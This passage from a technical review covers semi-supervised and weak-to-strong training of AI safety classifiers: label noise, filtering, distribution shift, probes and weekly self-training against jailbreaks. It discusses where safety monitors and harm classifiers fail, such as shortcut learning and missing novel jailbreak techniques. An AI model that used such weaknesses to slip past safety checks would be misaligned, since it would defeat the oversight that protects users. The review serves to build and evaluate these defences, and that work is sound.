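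Another approach is to use fewer of the teacher's labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model determines whether to use the weak label for each example. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still lag behind those trained on correct ones, and confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that students rarely recover as much of the gap when the teacher labels data unlike its own training data.

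### Labels that predict one another

If the student already knows the concept, it may not need a teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pre-trained model label its own training data with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The method searches for a set of labels D that fit together, as measured by

U(D) = w Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

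The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as calling response A better than B and also B better than A, and w sets the balance. The search goes as follows:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and choose the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
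4. Keep the result if U rises. If U falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

Because the search can relabel examples, it can undo early mistakes. On TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. Test accuracy was:

| Source of labels | Maths solutions | TruthfulQA | More helpful and harmless response |
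|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or human labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

ICM beat human labels in the comparison on responses, which is the closest to safety classification. But each training example had only one human label, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. More careful human labeling might have done better.

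The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, and it scored higher on safety. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't establish that people would find the assistant safer.

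ICM finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, ICM did no better than guessing. This result fits the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which treats the pre-trained model as the source of assumptions about which labels are plausible. ICM could fail in the same way on a company's unusual moderation rule if the prompt doesn't state the rule.

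Rare harm poses another problem, because giving every example the same label can make the labels easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions on the response comparisons, every example almost always got the same label. Separate yes-or-no harm labels have no such natural check. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. If every label is "safe" and the model predicts each with probability 0.99, the log probabilities sum to about −10. If the labels are correct and the model predicts the 990 safe ones at 0.99 but the 10 harmful ones at only 0.5, the sum is about −17. Labeling everything safe would therefore score higher in the search.

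### Tests where label-free methods fail

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests around such problems. They tested several kinds of probe and, in place of ICM, a method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. In this method, a model repeatedly labels examples and puts those labels in its next prompts.

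In a test on comments from news sites, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except repeated prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. A developer trying to build a classifier for one kind of harm could therefore get one that detects a different kind. In a test on maths solutions, telling the model that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points.

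In another test, the methods had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, almost every method had an AUC of 0.75 or less. The exception was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Its training data contained no commands, so the rarity of malicious ones could not affect it.

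The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on maths. Confidence may therefore not reveal which outputs a safety policy is unclear about. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed because people use these methods when they have no labels for testing them.

### What unlabelled data can add in theory

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, concluded that unlabelled data can't improve the guarantees for a given number of labels without very strong assumptions. They proved that, for simple classifiers on a line and a smooth distribution, knowing the complete distribution of unlabelled examples reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. At that factor, 200 labels plus unlimited unlabelled text would give no better guarantee than 400 labels alone. They conjectured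 that a similar limit holds generally.

This result covers the worst case, in which the true boundary may run through the middle of a cluster. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, assume instead that labels follow the clusters, and show that unlabelled data can then help a great deal, especially when there are enough unlabelled examples to reveal the clusters but too few labelled ones to do so.

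Suppose texts are spread along a line 8 units long, with a gap of 0.03 between the classes. With 200 labelled texts, the average spacing is 0.04, so the gap is hard to see. With 80,000 unlabelled texts, the spacing is 0.0001 and the gap is obvious. With 2,000 labelled texts, the spacing is 0.004, so the gap can be seen from the labelled texts alone. This may be one reason Dinută and colleagues found smaller gains on WildGuard prompts with 2,000 labels than with 200.

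Ben-David and colleagues also showed that common methods can mislead even when each class forms a single cluster. Low prevalence can cause this. Suppose safe and harmful texts follow bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. In balanced data, the density dips between the two peaks. With 1% harmful texts, it falls steadily from the safe peak, so there is no low-density gap for a boundary.

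These results have not settled when unlabeled data helps. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, challenged the belief that it saves only a few labels unless we assume a link between the labels and the data distribution. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, wrote that the conditions for improvement were still not fully understood.

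### Which conditions a developer can check

A developer can test whether a teacher's mistakes are scattered by running it on paraphrases of the outputs it got wrong. Suppose the teacher misses 30 of 150 harmful outputs with trusted labels. The developer writes ten paraphrases of each missed output, has people confirm that they are still harmful, and runs the teacher on them. If the teacher catches most paraphrases of an output, a student that labels paraphrases consistently could correct the original mistake. If the teacher misses most of them, the student will probably miss them too.

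Figures from Pinneri and Louizos suggest that many mistakes would fail this test. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B classified 72.5% of responses correctly. If half of its mistakes were harmful responses scored as safe, these made up about 14% of all responses. But fewer than 5% of the responses it scored as safe had any paraphrase it scored as unsafe. If both figures describe similar responses, then for most of the harmful responses it scored as safe, the model also scored every paraphrase as safe.

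Heavier rewording would connect more texts and so raise the expansion factor c, but it would also change more labels. People can estimate how often labels change by reading random pairs of original and reworded texts. If they find no changed labels in 100 pairs, the true rate could still be about 3%. When c is 5, a 3% rate adds 7.5 percentage points to the upper bound on the error. μ could be higher than the rate measured from pairs, because μ includes every text with at least one augmentation that changes its label.

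No practical test can check every set of texts that the expansion condition covers. Lang and colleagues trained many students on different samples and looked for the worst expansion among the results, but this search can miss worse cases. A small sample of trusted labels may also contain no examples from a rare language or style, so the developer has to assume that the teacher recognises harm there.

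## How label errors affect the classifier

Label noise can come from people as well as from a teacher model. The rate a is the share of harmful examples labelled safe, and the rate b is the share of safe examples labelled harmful.

### Random, class-dependent and content-dependent errors

Errors are random if every label has the same chance of being wrong, so the error rates of the two classes, a and b, are equal. They are class-dependent if a and b differ but every example in a class has the same chance of being mislabeled. They are content-dependent if the chance of an error varies with the text, as when annotators miss many veiled threats but hardly any open ones.

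Annotators who click without reading make nearly random errors. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found crowd workers who spent unreasonably little time on each review and often disagreed with experts and other workers. When the researchers tightened their procedure, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 on product reviews.

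Annotators who skim for alarming words make errors that depend on a text's content. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes harmless texts in BeaverTails that annotators marked unsafe because the topic was sensitive. In HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, annotators missed harm presented in the voice of a professional. But CourtGuard judged both datasets by a single outside policy, so some of these apparent errors may only show that the annotators followed different rules.

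An ambiguous policy also produces content-dependent errors, mostly on borderline texts. A labelling procedure can produce class-dependent errors. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experts chose only the most prominent of 15 harm categories for each training prompt, so every other category counted as absent. As a result, a is high and b is close to zero. The paper's 15,063 fully labelled validation and test prompts had 24,034 category labels, so keeping one label per prompt would lose about 37% of the labels.

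Teacher models mainly make content-dependent errors, because a model tends to repeat a mistake on similar texts. They also often have a higher error rate on one class than the other. Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, missed 26.4% of harmful prompts but flagged only 4.8% of safe ones.

### Errors and reasonable disagreement

A label is clearly an error if it contradicts a rule the policy states plainly. It is harder to justify calling either label an error when careful annotators read the same policy and still disagree.

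In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix. They chose prompts that an ensemble of classifiers had scored between 0.35 and 0.65 for harm, so these were much harder than average. Six university students labelled them without seeing the original labels, at a median of 57 seconds each. The new label differed from the original on 27.5% of the prompts. Among adversarial prompts, which are written to disguise their aim, 18.7% were relabelled from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

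Many of these changes may reflect disagreement between labellers. Where two or more students labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55. If half the prompts were harmful, two students disagreed about 22% of the time, nearly as often as the new labels differed from the old ones. The new labels were probably somewhat better, since replacing the old ones in training raised mean F1 on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811.

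*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) separates ambiguity from error more directly. Two raters sorted 240 model responses into safe, harmful and ambiguous, then resolved their disagreements. Only 132 responses were clearly safe or harmful. The sample was chosen to include many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so ambiguity is less common in ordinary data. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. Each model's roughly 30 mismatches are much better evidence of error than its verdicts on the ambiguous responses.

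A soft label can preserve reasonable disagreement among annotators. If three of five call a text harmful, the developer can train on a label of 0.6 instead of 1.

### How errors move the cut-off

Let p be the true probability that a text is harmful, and p̃ the probability that its label is "harmful". A text can get this label because it is harmful and the label is right, which has probability (1 − a)p, or because it is safe and the label is wrong, which has probability b(1 − p). Adding these gives

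p̃ = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

A classifier trained on the noisy labels learns p̃ instead of p. If it flags texts with a score of at least 0.5, it flags those for which

p ≥ (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

The table gives this cut-off for two invented cases and for the error rates of Llama Guard and of Kou and colleagues' procedure:

| Source of errors | a | b | True probability at the cut-off |
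|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors (invented) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mostly missed harm (invented) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B as teacher | 0.264 | 0.048 | 0.66 |
| One category per prompt | 0.373 | 0 | 0.80 |

If label errors are random, the classifier scores a text with a true probability of harm of 0.7 at 0.62 and flags it. If the errors are mostly harmful texts labeled harmless, it scores the same text at 0.43 and lets it pass. In that case, the classifier misses every harmful text with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.83, although it has learned enough to catch them.

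Self-training makes this worse. When a is 0.4, even a text that is certainly harmful scores only 0.6, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would select no harmful pseudo-labels. If a is above 0.5, no text reaches even the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The ranking of texts doesn't change as long as a + b is below 1, because p̃ still rises with p. A developer who knows the error rates can therefore correct the decisions by moving the cut-off. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.02, a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.31.

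Random errors don't move the cut-off, but they make it harder to learn. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped (a = b = 0.2), true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.44 and 0.56. Telling these apart takes nearly three times as many labels, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

### Why random errors are a mild test

Na tested how random errors affect LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters that outputs only labels. The training data had 127,465 conversations, and Na corrupted a random share of the labels. The scores are averages of F1 for prompt harm, response harm and refusal:

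| Labels corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard (395 million parameters) | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5 (220 million parameters) | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.81 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, and T5 lost 1.55. LeanGuard's scores come from one training run at each corruption level. Na also argues that guard models that reason before answering are no more robust to label noise, but did not test a reasoning model trained on corrupted labels.

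The formula explains much of LeanGuard's robustness. If 30% of labels in each class are wrong, every probability moves closer to 0.5 but none crosses it. With more than 100,000 examples, a classifier can still learn the pattern. A teacher's mistakes can do more damage because they can form a pattern themselves, as in the earlier example of the mislabelled language.

Chong and colleagues compared random errors with real human ones by replacing up to 20% of the training labels in a task that involved labelling the parts of speech in tweets. When the errors were random or class-dependent, accuracy on clean test labels stayed high. When the errors came from real annotators who had disagreed with experts, accuracy fell steadily, although it appeared to rise if the test labels had the same kind of errors. Class-dependent errors probably did little harm here because most words have one clear part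 of speech, so few were near a cut-off. Safety data have many more borderline cases.

### Measured error rates in safety datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, 2023) looked for label errors in 11 safety datasets. They turned each text into a vector and compared its label with the labels of the texts whose vectors were most similar. If most of those texts had the other label, the algorithm was likely to flag the label as an error. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in comments on news sites to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data.

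They also estimated a and b from how often neighbouring texts have the same label. If neighbours always share a true label, any disagreement between their labels must be noise. For example, if a = b = 0.2, three neighbours all have the same label only 52% of the time. The results included:

| Dataset | Labels flagged | Estimated a | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
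| Safe RLHF | 4.5% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.8% | 22.7% | 29.7% |

The two highest shares of flagged labels come largely from how Zhu and colleagues adapted the data. Anthropic's harmlessness data record which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues labelled that one harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful. The estimated a and b add up to 1, so the labels carry no information, and a BERT classifier trained on them was 49.7% accurate. For the Red-Team data, they split conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so "I just need help coming up with a plan" counted as harmful.

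The estimated rates for BeaverTails and Safe RLHF are fairly balanced and would move the cut-off only to 0.47 and 0.49, respectively. But the estimates are uncertain. The BeaverTails estimates imply that about 13% of its labels are wrong, nearly twice the share flagged. For Civil Comments, a b of 29.7% would mean that at least 29.7% of all labels were "toxic", but only 14% are.

Zhu and colleagues had people check 1,000 Civil Comments labels that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it hadn't. The checkers found 415 errors among the flagged labels and 189 among the unflagged ones. The researchers conclude that the algorithm finds 69% of errors, but that figure is so high only because half the sample was flagged. In the full dataset, where under 5% of labels are flagged, these rates imply that about 20% of labels are wrong and that the algorithm finds only a tenth of the errors. Much of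 that 20% may be disagreement among raters, because the researchers counted a comment as toxic if just 30% of the original raters had called it toxic.

The number of label errors found also depends on how strict the standard is when models do the checking. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in a test set of human preferences between responses. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. An error rate for a safety dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the standard and the method of checking.

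### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows a and b, the training loss can take them into account. Patrini and colleagues used corrections of this kind for neural networks in 2017. One version compares each noisy label ỹ with the classifier's prediction after the same noise has been applied to it:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(ỹᵢ, (1 − a − b) f(xᵢ) + b)

The loss is then lowest when f(x) equals the true probability p, so the developer can keep the cut-off at 0.5. The Elkan-Noto correction for positive-unlabelled learning makes a similar adjustment when b is 0.

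A developer can estimate a and b by comparing the noisy labels with trusted ones, though a few hundred trusted labels give only rough estimates. Zhu and colleagues' method needs no trusted labels, but it assumes that similar texts have the same true label. It would therefore mistake correct labels for errors on XSTest's contrasting prompts, which are worded alike but differ in safety, and it would miss errors when a group of similar texts has the same wrong label.

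Knowing a and b exactly doesn't correct errors that depend on a text's content, just as the Elkan-Noto correction fails when users report blatant harm more often than veiled harm. Suppose a is 0.40 and b is 0.02 overall, but the teacher misses 75% of veiled harmful texts. A veiled text that is certainly harmful then has a noisy probability of 0.25, which is below the corrected cut-off of 0.31, so the classifier passes it. The developer would need a separate error rate for veiled texts, and estimating it requires trusted labels that identify those texts.

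### Finding wrong labels

Ranking by loss is the simplest way to look for wrong labels. The developer trains a classifier on one part of the data, applies it to another part, and sorts those examples by loss, which is −log of the probability the classifier gives to the current label. If a text is labelled safe but the classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being harmful, its loss is 3.0, which puts it near the top of the list.

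Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues developed, adapts the threshold to each class. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, describe the steps:

1. Divide the data into parts, and score each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class, average the probability the model gives that class over the examples that have its label.
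3. Flag an example if its probability for a different class exceeds that class's average.

Suppose the model's average probability for the given label is 0.95 on texts labelled safe and 0.70 on texts labelled harmful. The method flags a text labelled safe as a possible label error if the model's probability of harm is above 0.70, but flags a text labelled harmful only if the probability of safe is above 0.95. These separate thresholds account for the model being less confident about harm.

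Chong and colleagues found that ranking labels by the loss of pre-trained language models was better at finding errors than earlier uses of confident learning with simpler models. On film reviews, 69% of the highest-ranked labels were wrong, compared with 41% for the older method. Applying confident learning to the language models' predictions made little difference.

Systematic errors were much harder to find. In one version of the tweet data, individual workers' errors made 5% of labels wrong, and 66% of the top-ranked labels were wrong. In another, 20% of labels were wrong because most of the crowd had made the same mistake, but only 48% of the top-ranked labels were wrong. The ranking was therefore about 13 times better than chance at finding individual errors but only 2.3 times better at finding shared ones. A model that has learned a mistake gives the wrong label a high probability,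 so that label has a low loss.

Early stopping also works better against random errors than systematic ones. A network usually learns patterns shared by many examples before it memorises isolated wrong labels, so stopping early can leave random errors unlearned. Na uses this to explain why one pass through the data makes LeanGuard robust. But a network can learn systematic errors early, because they are shared patterns too. Stopping early also leaves less time to learn rare harms. Without added noise, longer training raised LeanGuard's F1 slightly, from 82.90 to 83.37.

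### Relabelling by people and models

People can correct wrong labels instead of removing them, but checking every label is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ten judgements per label for the two million Civil Comments would cost about two million dollars. Models are cheaper, so developers often have models suggest corrections and people check some of them. *Protect* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a teacher model could change text labels in either direction while the researchers audited samples of the changes.

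Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured how often such corrections are right. They ran four language models with four prompts each on datasets about whether a text is factually consistent with its source. When the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two experts decided which was correct:

| Dataset | Models disagreed with label | Label was wrong |
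|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Changing every label that differed from the models' predictions would have made three of the four datasets worse. On PAWS, it would have corrected 6.2% of the labels and introduced errors into 16.3%. The predictions were right much more often when the models' confidence was high. When confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels that differed from the predictions were wrong. Removing or changing the labels that differed from high-confidence predictions improved the performance of models trained on the data by up to 4%.

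The experts checked only disputed labels, so the study could not find errors that the models shared with the original annotators. This limitation matters more when a language model also produced the original labels, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

Pseudo-labels can also fill in missing labels. For each harm category, Kou and colleagues rank the training prompts and mark the highest-ranked ones as positive, so that the share of positives matches the share in their fully labelled validation set. Their proof that this is better than treating missing labels as negative assumes that the pseudo-labels are at least as reliable. A developer would have to check that assumption for each category, especially the rare ones.

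### How filters remove rare harm

A correct label on an unusual text can surprise a model just as much as a wrong label on an ordinary one. Suppose a dataset has 150 texts labelled harmful, and a classifier trained on other data scores them as follows:

| Text labelled harmful | Number | Harm score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, of a familiar kind | 70 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Harmful, of a rare kind | 30 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
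| Safe, with a wrong label | 50 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

A filter that removes the 80 texts with the highest loss raises the share of correct "harmful" labels from 67% to 100%. But it also removes every example of the rare harm, so the next classifier can't learn it. MarginMatch's average pseudo-margin has the same weakness, because it also rejects labels to which the network has consistently assigned a low probability.

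Shevchenko and Bruches observed a similar imbalance on RuCoLA, a set of Russian sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Unacceptable sentences were the minority, but they made up 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning removed, and macro F1 fell from 0.664 to 0.626. A second method, which removes examples the model fails to learn over several passes, removed 1,234 examples, of which 1,160 were unacceptable sentences, and macro F1 fell to 0.644. The researchers did not check the removed labels by hand, and some were probably wrong. Each result comes from a single run.

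Filtering did help on the smallest dataset, which had 2,337 training examples. Confident learning removed 35% of them, and F1 rose from 0.644 to 0.658. Removing the same number at random lowered F1 to 0.523. That dataset seems to have had many wrong labels, and the filter removed examples from both classes in more similar numbers.

Some pipelines remove hard examples even after people have checked them. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes one that keeps a label if a language model agrees with it. If repeated model votes unanimously favour a different label, experts review the change. The pipeline relabels the example if they confirm the change and removes the example if they reject the change. Some of the removed examples may have been labelled correctly, with every model vote wrong. These are among the most useful examples for training because they show harm that the models miss or harmless text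 that they wrongly flag.

It is safer to use a filter to decide which labels people should check first. In the invented dataset, reading all 80 surprising texts would take about 75 minutes at the median pace of Ferrao and colleagues' annotators. If the readers judged them correctly, the developer could fix the 50 wrong labels and keep the 30 examples of rare harm.

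## When deployment data differ from training data

A classifier trained on correctly labeled data can still perform poorly if the outputs it classifies in deployment differ from its training data. This difference, called distribution shift, can come from a change in prevalence, style, topic, the policy, or the model that generates the outputs.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Do unlabelled outputs reveal it? | Can pseudo-labels repair it? |
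|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Yes, if the classifier's error rates have stayed the same | Seldom needed, because moving the cut-off is usually enough |
| Style or topic | They show that the texts are new, but not whether the classifier gets them wrong | Yes, if the teacher is still right about most of the new texts |
| Policy | No | No, unless the teacher follows the new policy |
| Model that writes the outputs | Usually, though the developer normally knows already | Partly, if the teacher can judge the new model's outputs |

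A policy change alters the correct labels for some texts but not the texts themselves, so p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. If a company bans gambling advice, a teacher trained under the old rules still labels that advice safe with high confidence. A developer can instead relabel the corpus with a teacher prompted with the new policy, or use a guard model that takes the policy as input, such as the one from Feng and colleagues. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for agents that developers update mainly by revising a written list of permitted and forbidden intents. A stronger model labels production examples without access to the classifier's output. An independent review then settles every disagreement and checks a sample of the agreements, which may catch mistakes the two models share.

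When a developer replaces the model that writes the outputs, old labels on prompts stay valid, but old labels on responses describe text the new model may never write. The developer can send the labelled prompts to the new model and have people label a sample of its responses. A probe trained on the old model's activations stops working, because the new model has different activations. But the developer can easily retrain it by running the old labelled texts through the new model and using the new activations with the same labels.

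### Estimating prevalence from the flagged share

Let q be the share of outputs the classifier flags, r its recall and s its false-positive rate. With prevalence π, harmful outputs contribute πr to the flagged share and safe ones contribute (1 − π)s. Solving q = πr + (1 − π)s for π gives

π = (q − s) / (r − s)

If a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 3% of outputs, the estimated prevalence is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1.3%, and about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

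Now suppose the false-positive rate has risen unnoticed to 3%, perhaps because a news story led many users to ask harmless questions about weapons. Every flag is then a false alarm, and the true share of harmful outputs is zero. The classifier flags 3% of outputs in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by the flagged share alone.

Even without a shift, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in s. If the 2% figure for s comes from 1,000 safe examples with trusted labels, its 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, and the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. Collecting more unlabelled outputs doesn't narrow this range.

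A second threshold can sometimes expose the problem. Suppose a stricter threshold has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If prevalence is 1.3%, as first estimated, it should flag about 0.8% of outputs. If it flags only 0.3%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.2%, so some error rate must have changed. Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence that the error rates have stayed the same, because false alarms could have risen at both thresholds.

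Reading a few flagged outputs is a better check. If prevalence is 1.3%, about a third of the flagged outputs are harmful, so ten chosen at random would all be harmless only 1.5% of the time.

Once the developer has a reliable estimate of the new prevalence, a calibrated classifier doesn't need retraining. The developer can correct its scores for the new prior odds, as with the teacher trained on balanced data. If prevalence rises from 1% to 5%, a text that scored 0.30 now has a 69% chance of being harmful. Self-training also needs the new estimate if it selects a fixed share of each class, as Ludwig and colleagues recommend for changes of domain.

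### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

Unlabelled outputs can show that style or topic has changed, but measuring the loss of accuracy requires labels. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this loss for linear probes using 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

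In ordinary cross-validation, random parts of the pooled data take turns as the test set, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out:

| Model under the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
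| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs printed for Qwen 3.5 2B differ by 16.9 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a malicious prompt scores below a benign one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. The held-out AUC pools scores from many probes, each trained on different datasets, so it compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another. If the probes' scales differ, the ranking gets worse even if each probe works well on its own dataset. Accuracy, which doesn't mix probes this way, also fell, but unevenly. When the probe had not trained on data from the same source, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The losses are also hard to predict. On a held-out set of attacks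 against agents, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

One explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these also gives the label. Such features are easy to find, since a simple classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

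Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and training against features that identify the dataset. They changed the overall held-out result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised the result on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, presumably because those directions also carry information about harm. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Switching off 14 suspicious features changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and the left-out datasets may contain attacks unlike those in the other datasets.

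A boundary fitted less closely to the training data may work better on new data. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested probes on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. On benchmarks used in training, a probe based on the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.954 for one with fitted linear boundaries. But on the hardest benchmarks left out of training, the probe based on averages separated safe from unsafe prompts more reliably. A developer who compared the two only on benchmarks used in training would choose the fitted boundaries, despite their weaker performance on the hardest new ones.

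### How pseudo-labels spread a shortcut

Suppose a developer's labelled set has 1,000 harmful prompts, all written as role-play, and 1,000 safe ones, all taken from work emails. A teacher can classify every one correctly by format alone. The developer then runs it on 10,000 unlabelled prompts:

| Format | Harmful | Safe | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 100 | 900 | Harmful |
| Plain text | 50 | 8,950 | Safe |

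The teacher mislabels the 900 innocent role-plays and the 50 plainly worded harmful prompts. These are the most valuable examples in the pool because they show that a prompt's format doesn't determine whether it is harmful. With the teacher's labels, all 12,000 training examples fit the rule that role-play is harmful, so training gives the student no signal to learn a different one.

A confidence threshold doesn't help, because the format is unmistakable and the teacher's scores are close to 0 or 1. A test set drawn from the original two sources doesn't help either, because the student would be 100% accurate on it. Dinută and colleagues saw losses on other datasets with 2,000 labels, which would fit this explanation, but neither they nor Fomin tested whether pseudo-labels strengthen shortcuts.

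The developer could break the link between format and harm by rewriting some harmful role-plays as emails and some safe emails as role-plays. These examples are already labelled, so the teacher model's errors can't affect their labels, but the rewriting has to preserve the harm. Fomin's seven remedies did not include this one.

### Adapting in small steps

Self-training can adapt a classifier to a shift in the data if the shift is gradual. Ananya Kumar and colleagues analysed this in 2020 under the name gradual self-training. A classifier labels data that have shifted only slightly, a student model learns from those labels, and the student labels the next batch.

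In the earlier example, safe texts lie between 0 and 4 on a line, harmful ones lie between 6 and 10, and the boundary is at 5. Suppose both groups move 0.5 to the right each week. After one week, safe texts reach 4.5 and harmful ones start at 6.5, so the old boundary still labels every text correctly, and the student moves it to 5.5, the middle of the new gap. After six weekly updates, safe texts lie between 3 and 7, and the boundary is at 8. If a developer instead waited six weeks and then used the original boundary, it would label half the safe texts harmful, and the student would learn that mistake.

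Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested weekly self-training on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall over the whole period was:

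| Training | Recall |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

Pseudo-labels therefore worked as well as human labels for every earlier prompt. But the drift in this dataset is mild. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled by popularity on a website and combined with different harmful requests, so the detector was given the same templates many times. Jailbreaks also made up 17% of the prompts, far more than the share of harmful content in ordinary traffic. The researchers assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. They also assumed that a prompt's correct label never changes, which rules out policy changes.

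Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails when a completely new technique appears. For such cases, they built a monitor that checks a prompt's effect instead of its wording. When a response looks harmful, the monitor separates the harmful request from the text around it, then tests whether that text also produces harmful answers when paired with ten other requests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2%, but the monitor caught some new attacks that the detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert analysts, because its false alarms make its labels risky to use for automatic retraining.

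### When the classes don't match

Pseudo-labels also suffer when the labelled and unlabelled data contain the classes in different proportions. Kutt, Ramteke and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Credibility Propagation for Reliable Semi-supervised Learning*, tested this on photographs. They started with 400 labelled images in each of four classes and removed most of the labels from two of them, while the unlabelled images stayed balanced. Accuracy was:

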